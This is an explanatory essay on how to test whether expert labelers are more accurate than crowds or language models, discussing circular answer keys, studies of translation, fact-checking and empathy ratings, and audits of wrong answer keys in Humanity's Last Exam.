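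5. If a test is impossible, and step 3 gives little reason for confidence, treat the label as one piece of evidence and look for others.

One criterion for the bicarbonate question is that an answer should recommend about 150 milliequivalents at first. Intensive care physicians treat acidic blood routinely, and a repeat blood test shows them the effect of a dose within hours, so their credential is a fairly good reason to defer to them on how far 150 milliequivalents will correct the acidity. It is a weaker reason to defer to them on whether that dose makes the patient more likely to survive, because patients this ill die for many reasons and a single physician sees too few of them to tell what a different dose would have done. A trial could overturn the physician's opinion on that question.

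## Testing whether experts label more accurately than crowds

Researchers have compared experts with crowds on a much larger scale than a builder testing a few applicants could, sometimes with hundreds of raters and thousands of items. But they have rarely had known outcomes to score the raters against. Many used the experts' own labels as the reference instead, which largely decides the result in the experts' favor.

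### What a fair comparison needs

Experts and crowd raters should label the same items, because a group that gets easier ones will look more accurate. They also need the same instructions, time and material. If physicians get ten minutes per answer and a medical library while crowd raters get thirty seconds, the physicians may do better because of their training or because of the extra time and the library. Such a comparison can show a builder which arrangement works better in practice, but not whether physicians are better raters. Both groups should also provide the same number of labels per item. Averaging three people's ratings removes some of their careless slips, so a panel of three experts has an advantage over a single crowd rater that has nothing to do with expertise.

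Having both groups label the same items also makes it easier to tell a real difference from luck. Suppose the experts are right on 85 of 100 answers and the crowd on 80. On most answers, both groups are right or both are wrong, so the evidence comes from the rest, where perhaps the experts alone are right on 12 and the crowd alone on 7. If the groups were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 36% of the time. With 1,000 answers, a split of 120 to 70 would be very unlikely to happen by luck.

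Finally, the reference label should come from neither group, and this is the hardest condition to meet.

### When the expert is also the answer key

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no items, an expert gets about 80 right, a pooled crowd vote gets about 90 right, and their errors are independent. A researcher who doesn't know the true answers uses the expert's labels as the reference, so the expert scores 100%. The crowd scores 74%, because it matches the expert on 72 items that both get right and 2 that both get wrong. The researcher reports that the crowd is 26 points less accurate than the expert, when it is 10 points more accurate.

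Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six language models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the label that experts had agreed on when they built the datasets. GPT-4o matched 67.8% of the labels. Tseng and colleagues conclude that there is a notable gap between the models and human experts, but they did not give the same test to people, because newly hired experts might be less qualified than the original ones and crowd raters might not know enough. The size of the gap depends on how many of the labels a second set of experts would have matched, which could be 95% or 75%.

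The answer key can also come from a single person. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students classify sentences from TED talks by whether the speaker was expressing a feeling, judging someone's behaviour or assessing a thing. One senior researcher's labels for 440 of the sentences became the gold standard. Imamovic and colleagues describe the task as highly subjective, so a student who disagrees with the researcher may be reading the theory differently. The disagreement is therefore evidence that the two apply different standards, not that the researcher is more accurate.

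A test can also be circular when a model, rather than an expert, supplies the reference labels. In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, Liu and Hou (2026) pooled the labels of twelve small models on 12,277 pieces of text from research papers and scored them against GPT-4's labels. This method counted a pooled label as wrong whenever it was correct and GPT-4's was not.

A circular reference can also make a model look better than people. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching, a task on which human experts were very unreliable. Some models achieved "super-human" results by the usual measures, but with methods that allow for unreliable labels, Hardy found spurious correlations and racial biases in both model and human ratings. A model can match human labels better than another human does if it learns the raters' typical habits, including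 their prejudices, but doesn't make their random errors.

### Getting out of the circle

The best solution is to score both groups against an outcome label. Dermatologists and crowd raters could judge photographs of skin lesions that were later biopsied, or mathematicians and students could judge proofs before a proof checker does. The choice of items can still favour one group. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a test set made from biopsies leaves out many of the cancers that doctors mistook for harmless moles, which are the mistakes that would count most heavily against the experts.

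When outcomes are unavailable, researchers can leave the tested expert out of the consensus and score both that expert and the crowd against the other experts. Suppose a second expert in the earlier example is also right on 80 items, with independent errors. The second expert matches the first on 68 items and the crowd matches the first on 74, so this method correctly ranks the crowd above the second expert.

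This test works only if the experts don't share many errors. If the second expert also makes 15 of the first expert's 20 mistakes, the two experts match on 90 items. The crowd still matches on 74 and now looks much worse, although nobody's accuracy has changed. Leaving an expert out removes that person's own label from the reference, but the reference still reflects beliefs shared across the profession, including mistaken ones.

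The remaining option is to re-examine the items on which two sets of labels differ, using a document that can settle them. This takes relatively little work, because usually far fewer items are disputed than undisputed. The people who re-examine them shouldn't know which label came from whom. They will miss every item that both sides mislabeled in the same way, unless they check a random sample of the undisputed items too.

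### How many crowd raters it takes to match an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known early comparison. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to repeat five labelling jobs that already had reference labels, and collected ten labels for every item. In one job, raters scored each of 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive it was overall. Six experts had already scored the headlines, so Snow and colleagues could compare each expert with the average of the other five.

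Correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when there is no such relationship. A single expert's scores had an average correlation of about 0.60 with those of the other experts, while a single crowd rater's had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' scores. Averaging the scores of four crowd raters raised the correlation to 0.61, and averaging ten raised it to 0.69. Two crowd raters were enough to match one expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and on fear even ten fell slightly short.

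On average, it took four crowd raters to match one expert, but averaging four experts' ratings would also have beaten a single expert. Because the score is a correlation, a crowd that rated every headline 20 points too angry would get the same score. There is also probably no fact about how much fear a headline contains apart from how people react to it. The experiment shows that a small crowd can reproduce the experts' standard, which is useful, but it doesn't show who is more accurate.

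In another job, raters decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country in each of 177 passages. The crowd's majority disagreed with the reference label on only one passage, by nine votes to one. The passage began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and its reference label was "head of a company". Snow and colleagues looked at the passage again and corrected the label.

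Fact-checking is a harder test, because the answer often isn't in the text. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) obtained 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 American laypeople each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening lines, and half also saw the publisher's web domain. The researchers then used these ratings to form politically balanced crowds of different sizes.

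All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49.3% of the articles, choosing from "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", and their more detailed accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When laypeople could see the publisher, the average rating of eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which wasn't significantly lower than the correlation among the fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

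This comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did. The 0.62 is for one fact-checker against another, while the crowd's figures are against the average of three, which is less noisy. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, 0.66 against the average corresponds to about 0.57 against a single fact-checker. By that measure, 22 laypeople agreed with a fact-checker slightly less than another fact-checker did. But the laypeople came close with much less information, having read only a few lines and done no research.

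Because the two groups had different material, the study compares two procedures and not just two kinds of people. The fact-checkers are also the reference, so it can't show that either group is closer to the truth. It does give a platform good reason to think that a modest crowd can predict what fact-checkers would say, particularly when they would all say the same thing. A crowd's ratings could tell "true" articles from the rest with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and of 0.74 to 0.78 when they weren't. (AUC is the chance that the crowd rates a randomly chosen true article above one that isn't.)

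### Errors that a crowd doesn't notice

Crowds did much worse at judging good machine translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, collected new ratings for news translations from a 2020 competition, 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each set included ten versions of the text, two or three of which humans had written. Crowd raters and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0, for nonsense, to 6, for perfect meaning and grammar. All the raters were native speakers of the language they were reading the translations in. These are some of the average scores from Chinese into English, with ranks out of ten:

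| Translation | Crowd | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The professionals rated everything more strictly, but they also saw a clear gap between human and machine translations where the crowd saw almost none. The two groups also disagreed about a German translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowd raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

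Each segment got three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd, so the comparison is slightly uneven. The extra ratings make the professionals' average steadier, but they wouldn't create a gap of about 0.3 points between human and machine translations. A more serious concern is that professional translators may like the way other professionals translate.

Bias is a less likely explanation because Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of six translators per language pair highlight individual errors and give each one a type and a severity. Most major errors received 5 penalty points and most minor ones 1. These translators also ranked the human translations first. In German, the machines received 4.3 times as many penalty points for mistranslations as the humans did. A bilingual reader can check a highlighted error against the original, which isn't possible with a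 bare score of 4. The rankings alone would show only that the professionals applied a different standard, but together with the marked errors they are fairly strong evidence that the professionals were more accurate. An independent check of a sample of the marks would make the case stronger.

### When experts and crowds are answering different questions

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowd raters and three language models answered the same 21 questions about them, with little or no training. The researchers measured how far the experts agreed with one another on each question and used this as the benchmark for everyone else, rather than treating the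 expert labels as ground truth.

They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than near misses. The median across the questions was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (median kappa 0.77) but poorly on one question about whether a reply showed understanding (0.29). When experts agree that little, a low score against their labels could result from a problem with the question.

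The crowd rated more generously than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowd raters agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd raters may give people credit for good intentions, while the experts apply a theory about what effect the words have.

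Some of the questions ask how a reply would make the person with the problem feel, and in one of the datasets those people had given their own ratings. These ratings are the nearest thing to an outcome label in the study. The crowd matched them better than the experts did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11, though the experts may well be right about the theory.

This result isn't a clear win for the crowd, since 0.33 is still low. Kumar and colleagues also warn that people who have just received support and people who rate it may both give inflated scores out of politeness. Comparing only which replies each group preferred, and ignoring the overall level of the scores, would help separate politeness from insight. For now, the study mostly shows that experts and crowds use different standards. To choose the right raters, a builder has to decide whether "empathic"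 should mean what the theory recommends or what the recipient feels.

In Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, the difference between groups also comes partly from a convention. Crowd raters, students, a language model and an expert each labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, raters decided which of five topics a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. In the harder task, they also marked the exact phrase that named the topic. Donhauser and colleagues then trained models on each group's labels and tested them on 924 other sentences labelled by two experienced annotators.

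The F1 scores below are for one of these models, a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses a correct label or adds a wrong one.

| Source of training labels | Topic and opinion | Topic, opinion and exact phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 85.64 | 65.46 |
| Students | 85.71 | 69.33 |
| Language model | 84.85 | 66.24 |
| Expert | 86.39 | 71.47 |

On the easier task, it hardly mattered who did the labelling. The students did well even though two of them misread the instructions and marked topics as "neutral" when the sentence never mentioned them. Three students labelled each sentence, and a majority vote probably removed many of these errors.

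The expert's six-point advantage over the crowd on the harder task is more difficult to interpret. The "expert" was a single PhD student who had helped to curate the original dataset. This person reviewed the existing labels, accepting 1,333, changing 92 and removing 10. The two annotators who labelled the test sentences had refined the rules as they went along, for instance on whether a job title counts as a topic phrase, and an insider would know such rules better. Some crowd raters did make plain mistakes, such as marking fragments of sentences, so the gap doesn't come only from unfamiliarity with the rules. Still, it measures how faithfully people followed a convention rather than how well they detected a fact.

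On both tasks, the language model's five labeling runs agreed with one another far more closely than the human raters did. But its labels made better training data than the expert's only on the harder task, and only when the same model was also being tested.

### Settling disputes with documents

When people disagree about facts taken from hospital records, someone can resolve the disagreement by rereading the records. Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, used 2,416 reports on operations to remove blood clots from the brain. Hospital staff without formal clinical training had already extracted eight facts from each case, such as whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug. Zhong and colleagues had a language model do the same. For each fact, they then randomly drew 20 cases where the model and the staff disagreed,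 and asked two senior stroke physicians and four medical students to decide the correct answer.

The model was right in all 20 disputes about the clot-dissolving drug. The staff and the model had agreed on about 95% of the reports that could be compared, so these disputes don't show that the staff were usually wrong. On intracranial angioplasty, in which a surgeon widens an artery inside the skull with a balloon, the staff were right in 95% of disputes and the model in 5%. Zhong and colleagues say the model outperformed the staff on seven of the eight facts, but their results show it did so on six, with a loss on angioplasty and a tie on intracranial stents.

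The physicians' scores are circular. Each physician's vote had a weight of 0.7, while the four students' votes had weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.8. When the physicians agreed, they outvoted all the students, so a physician could be "wrong" only by disagreeing with the other one. Their scores of 95% or more therefore show that they nearly always agreed. The first-year students' scores are more informative because their votes had so little weight. They did nearly as well as the physicians on the clot-dissolving drug and on stroke severity, which the reports usually state directly. But one of them scored only 50% on intracranial angioplasty, and one scored 65% on stents in the neck.

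It is also unclear how much the disputes show about the patients. The staff had used both the reports and hospital tables, which often included details missing from the reports, while the physicians and students saw only the reports. A staff member could therefore have recorded correctly what happened to a patient and still have lost the dispute. The study shows whose labels better fit the physicians' reading of the reports, which is somewhat different from whose labels were more accurate about the patients.

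Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used data better suited to this test. Each label in their four datasets records whether a short text is consistent with a source passage, so the passage contains everything needed to decide whether the label is correct. A group of language models relabelled 160 items from each dataset. When the models' answer differed from the original label, two people judged the item again without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreement.

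They found errors in 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. One original label marked the text "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a passage that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. Going by the published percentages, the models and the original labels disagreed on about 182 of the 640 items, and the original label was wrong in about 84 of these, or 46%. When the models were more than 95% confident, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

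Here the re-examined labels are more accurate in the ordinary sense, since anyone can compare the text with the passage. But the two "experts" had co-written the paper and knew the task well; they weren't specialists in the subjects of the passages, so the result is better evidence for careful reading than for credentials. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers, with only minimal screening, to label 400 of the items three times each, and the workers' kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. Workers who had done more items produced better labels, and Nahum and colleagues note that selected and trained crowds might do better.

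The correction also favours the language models. Nobody checked the items where the models agreed with the original label, so the models' answers to those items counted as right. If 5% of those 458 or so items were wrong, there would be another 23 errors, all in the models' favour. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while an older model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. GPT-4 was one of the models used to pick the items for re-examination. Much of its gain is probably real, but rechecking some undisputed items would show how much.

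### Where to expect a difference

Expertise helps most when an ordinary reader wouldn't notice that an answer is wrong. A mistranslation in fluent English looks fine to anyone who can't compare it with the Chinese, and a medical answer can sound sensible but give the wrong dose. Specialised vocabulary also causes trouble. The stroke reports described the same balloon procedure in several ways, including "balloon remodeling", which is probably one reason why the model and one of the first-year students did badly on it. The hospital staff did well on it without medical degrees, but they had years of experience, training from specialists, and the tables.

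Adding more crowd raters doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of spotting a certain kind of mistranslation. Even if their judgements are independent, a majority of nine will spot it only about 10% of the time. If each rater has a 70% chance, the majority will spot it about 90% of the time. Pooling therefore helps when most raters would get an item right on their own and hurts when most would get it wrong. A little training isn't always enough either. Crowd raters for one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used had an hour of training, but on whether a reply explored the person's experiences and feelings, their kappa with the experts was only 0.51, compared with a median of 0.76 between experts. On the other two questions, though, they agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts typically agreed with one another.

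Crowds do about as well as experts when the item contains everything a rater needs and the instructions make clear what counts as each label. Examples include sorting restaurant opinions by topic and deciding which of two events in a news story happened first. On the event-ordering task, Snow and colleagues' crowd matched 94% of the reference labels.

Most real datasets mix easy items with hard ones, which can hide the value of expertise. Suppose 95% of the answers in a test are easy to judge, and experts and crowd raters both label 98% of those correctly. The other 5% are plausible wrong answers, of which the experts catch 80% and the crowd 40%. Overall the experts score 97.1% and the crowd 95.1%, and a builder could decide that a two-point gain isn't worth paying for. If the plausible wrong answers are the ones that could hurt someone, the builder should collect enough of them to score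 separately.

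## Writing and auditing a test set made by experts

People who build difficult tests usually ask experts to write the questions. The experts also supply the answers, so every score depends on those answers being correct. The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Three groups, including the organisers, have rechecked its answers, and each found that experts dispute a sizeable share.

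### How experts wrote the exam

When HLE appeared, leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, so MMLU could no longer separate them well. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a paper in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes how the organisers gathered harder questions. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics. One question outside mathematics asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

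Each contributor submitted a question, a short answer and a written rationale. The rules excluded anything open to personal interpretation, and the organisers told reviewers to reject questions about ethics. So every item should rest on a fact or an established rule, and an answer key that conflicts with it is wrong.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with a question in the test set could also become a co-author of the paper.

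The organisers first tested each question on up to six models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question that called for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it, and about 6,000 candidates remained afterwards. In the second, the organisers and reviewers who had done well in the first round chose the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept a private set to check later whether models were doing better on the public questions just because they had seen them.

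None of these steps required a second person to work out the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reproduces the instructions to reviewers. The organisers asked them to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but said they could skip this if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organisers expected the whole review to take three to five minutes. The grades in both rounds mostly concerned how difficult and advanced a question was. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose "unsure", but no grade showed that a reviewer had solved the question independently and got the same answer.

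The *Nature* paper's abstract describes each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", which is hard to reconcile with a review process that excused people from verifying solutions that took a long time to check. For many questions, the contributor was probably the only person who had derived the answer before the exam came out, so the answer key for those questions is a single expert's label.

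### Why filtering for difficulty collects wrong keys

Experts make some mistakes in any test. HLE's first step keeps only the questions that models failed, which makes the error rate higher in the finished test than among submissions.

A model can fail a question because the question is hard, or because the key is wrong and the model's answer doesn't match it. The filter treats both cases the same way. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 10% of the keys are wrong. Models rarely happen to give the same wrong answer as the contributor, so 95% of the questions with wrong keys pass. How many sound questions pass depends on how good the models are:

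| | Submitted | Pass if models solve 60% of sound questions | Pass if models solve 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Sound | 900 | 360 | 90 |
| Share with wrong keys | 10% | 21% | 51% |

The contributors are equally careful in both cases. More generally, if *w* is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, *p* the share of those that pass, and *s* the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

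share of wrong keys among the survivors = *wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

As *s* approaches 1, the share of wrong keys approaches 100%. A builder who repeats this procedure with better models will therefore get a worse test, unless contributors make fewer mistakes or someone catches more of them afterwards.

Only about 19% of the attempts at writing HLE questions got past the models, so this filter could have turned a small error rate into a large one. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those passed, they would account for about 2,660 of the 13,000 questions, or 20%. This is only a rough illustration, because one question could account for several attempts. For example, when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change details such as the number of options. Rewriting a question until the models fail can make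 it ambiguous as well as harder.

The filter also selects for particular kinds of mistake. If a contributor believes a common misconception, some model will probably give the same wrong answer, and the filter will drop the question. The wrong keys that survive tend to contradict what most textbooks would suggest. Some people who disagree with the textbooks know something the rest of the field doesn't, and they are the contributors HLE was meant to attract. Nobody can tell them from contributors who made a mistake by looking only at the models' answers.

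Expert review could repair the damage, but only if it were very accurate. In the example where models solve 90% of sound questions, reviewers would need to catch 95% of the wrong answer keys, without rejecting any sound questions, to bring the final share of wrong keys down to 5%. Reviewers who spend a few minutes per question and mostly grade its difficulty are unlikely to be that accurate.

The prizes didn't help either, because a contributor could qualify for one whether the models failed because the question was hard or because the answer key was wrong. Even an honest contributor who made a mistake would see every model fail and take that as confirmation that the question was hard.

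### What the chemistry and biology audits found

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, carried out the best-known outside audit of HLE. Biology and chemistry experts, using FutureHouse's tools, compared the answers to the text-only questions in those subjects with published research. They concluded that 29% of the questions (±3.7 percentage points, 95% confidence) had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong, which it thought had produced "gotcha" questions. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

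Some of FutureHouse's examples are more convincing than others. One question asks how long staff may use a single-dose ampule of medicine after puncturing it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, based on the United States Pharmacopeia's standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the standards to mean that the one-hour limit applies only to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately, and an independent expert agreed. Because the question is about a rule, anyone can check the official answer by reading the relevant passage carefully. FutureHouse also found a presentation slide on a pharmacy regulator's website that could mislead a reader into answering "one hour", and suggested it as a possible source of the mistake.

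Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it. Calculations suggest it would be a solid, and some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble. It doesn't appear in published tables of the noble gases on Earth. More expertise wouldn't settle the question, because the answer depends on what "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter" mean.

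The evidence against a third key is weaker. The official answer is that people have recorded adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found reports of related insects doing so but none of snakeflies. The contributor's rationale mentioned several papers without identifying them. FutureHouse's failure to find a record is a reason to doubt the key, but a record may still exist. If other items in the 29% are like this, some of those keys may be correct.

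The HLE team then re-reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers per question and letting the question writers reply. The *Nature* paper reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. If a single dissenting reviewer had counted as a dispute, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. So most of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from what counts as a dispute.

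The team had reasons for preferring the lower figure. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. That is a good argument for using more than one reviewer, since an auditor's first objection can be as mistaken as a contributor's answer. The team also points out that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. This is a weaker defence. The contributor may be right, but if nobody else can check the answer, a mismatch with one person's report doesn't show that a model is wrong.

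Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers who didn't know this looked for an answer that the literature fully supported. A model may make the same mistake if the question doesn't make the standard clear.

The question authors' involvement could raise or lower the rate. They know their questions best and can clear up misreadings, but they may also want to defend them, because their names are on the questions and some won prizes. An auditor with a valid objection might give in to a confident specialist. A cleaner process would let the author reply in writing and have a third expert decide.

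Before the release, the team recruited students from leading US universities to fully solve samples of questions from the whole exam. The team used the first sample to identify common faults, removed or revised similar questions, then drew a second sample. The final estimated disagreement rate was 15.4%. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, or 300 according to the paper's earlier version. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%, so this result doesn't show that the rest of HLE is any more reliable than its biology and chemistry questions.

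Like any measure of agreement, the disagreement rate isn't an error rate. Some disagreements are over questions that specialists haven't settled, as is common among physicians with complex cases, and the original key may turn out to be right.

### Sorting all 2,500 questions

In 2026 a larger project attempted to check and repair the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, worked in two stages.

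In the first, outside specialists judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several leading models made eight attempts at each question without seeing the answer key, and another model compared their answers with the key. If strong models all failed in the same way, that could prompt a closer look, but agreement among models didn't count as proof. In-house experts then reviewed all of this and accepted a question only if both it and its answer appeared sound. They accepted 668 questions without changes.

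The second stage covered questions that looked faulty but repairable. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections that kept each question's original purpose, models generated others, and in-house experts chose among them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were labeled "uncertain", for instance because experts disagreed or because nobody on the project had the right knowledge. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question about classics may be labeled "uncertain" only because no classicist looked at it.

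It would be a mistake to conclude that just 668 of the 2,500 questions had correct keys. Many of the revised ones had a fault only in the rationale, which has no effect on scores. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the changes, and looked separately at those where they had corrected the question or the key. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | All questions: original | All questions: verified | Corrected questions: original | Corrected questions: verified |
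|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points overall. In the table, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the corrected questions and 10 on the whole exam, so roughly 26% of the questions must have needed a correction that affects scores. The other models give similar figures. Some corrections changed a question's wording rather than its key, which would make the share of wrong keys lower than 26%, but the uncertain group must contain some wrong keys too. The estimate is of the same order as the other audits' figures, even though this audit used different people and a different standard.

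Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops the Qwen models, so they had an interest in the results. The results show little sign that they favoured their own model. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1, and the order of the models in the table didn't change.

More seriously, the corrections could have favoured models in general. The models that proposed corrections had access to earlier models' answers, and the in-house experts could see the proposals. If the experts relied on these proposals, the new answer keys would match the answers models tend to give, and scores would rise whether or not the keys were right.

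The pattern of scores fits this worry. Grok 4.1 got 43% on the corrected questions but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on all the others. GPT-5.2 got 52% and about 40%. The filter would also produce this pattern, because an easy question could get into HLE only if its key was wrong, and models will get such a question right once someone corrects the key. The uncorrected questions also include the uncertain group, where remaining errors lower the scores. Experts who haven't seen any model's answer could solve a sample of the corrected questions to find out how much each explanation contributes.

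### A disputed question

One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to make language models write faster. A model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model quickly proposes several tokens, and the main "target" model checks them. The target model accepts a proposed token *t* with probability

min(1, P_target(*t*) / P_draft(*t*))

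where each P is the probability that the model in question gives to the token. If the target model thinks the token at least as likely as the draft model does, it always accepts. The HLE question describes someone who checks their code by using the same model in both roles, and asks for the expected acceptance rate.

The original answer was "less than 1". The contributor reasoned that a graphics chip uses different routines to process one token than to process several together. The routines round numbers slightly differently, so the two sets of probabilities don't match exactly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to say the ratio is always exactly 1, reasoning that the same model gives the same probabilities.

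Each answer is right under one reading of the question. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and the draft model gives each a probability of 0.5, but because of rounding, the target model gives them 0.5001 and 0.4999. The target model always accepts the first token and accepts the second 99.98% of the time, so the overall acceptance rate is 0.9999. Someone who ran the check on real hardware could well see a number like that. But without rounding, the algorithm's acceptance rate is 1, and most people who know the method would take the question to be about the algorithm.

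Zhai and colleagues classified the fault as an incorrect answer with a factual error in the rationale. Calling the question ambiguous seems more accurate, and adding the words "ignoring rounding error" would fix it. A competent model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter and get into the exam.

Other corrections are less debatable. In one mathematics question, the reviewers worked through small cases and found that the official formula gave wrong results. In a medical question, the contributor attributed a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, to the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. A second specialist answering either question independently would probably have noticed the problem.

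### What key errors do to the scores

When HLE was new, its errors hardly affected the results. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and even if 15% of the keys were wrong, correcting them would have added only a point or two. The effect grows as models improve. Let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and *m* the share of wrong keys that it happens to match:

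score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

If *e* is 15.4%, the HLE team's overall disagreement rate, a model that answers every question correctly (*a* = 1, *m* = 0) scores 84.6%. If *e* is 26%, as the corrections in *HLE-Verified* loosely suggest, it scores 74%. The *Nature* paper calls this limit the "noise ceiling".

When a model scores near the ceiling, most of its apparent errors come from wrong answer keys. A model that answers 95% of sound questions correctly, and matches none of the wrong keys, would lose about 4 points for its own mistakes and 15 for the contributors'. A model can score above the ceiling only by matching wrong keys. Even a model that answered every sound question correctly would have to match about 35% of the wrong keys to reach 90%. It might do so by having memorised the public answers or by making the same mistakes as the contributors, so the points above the ceiling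 wouldn't be evidence of knowledge.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a corrected version with 1,000 questions. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original as a legacy test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on HLE-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the questions differ. A high score on the original would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of its answer keys are still wrong.

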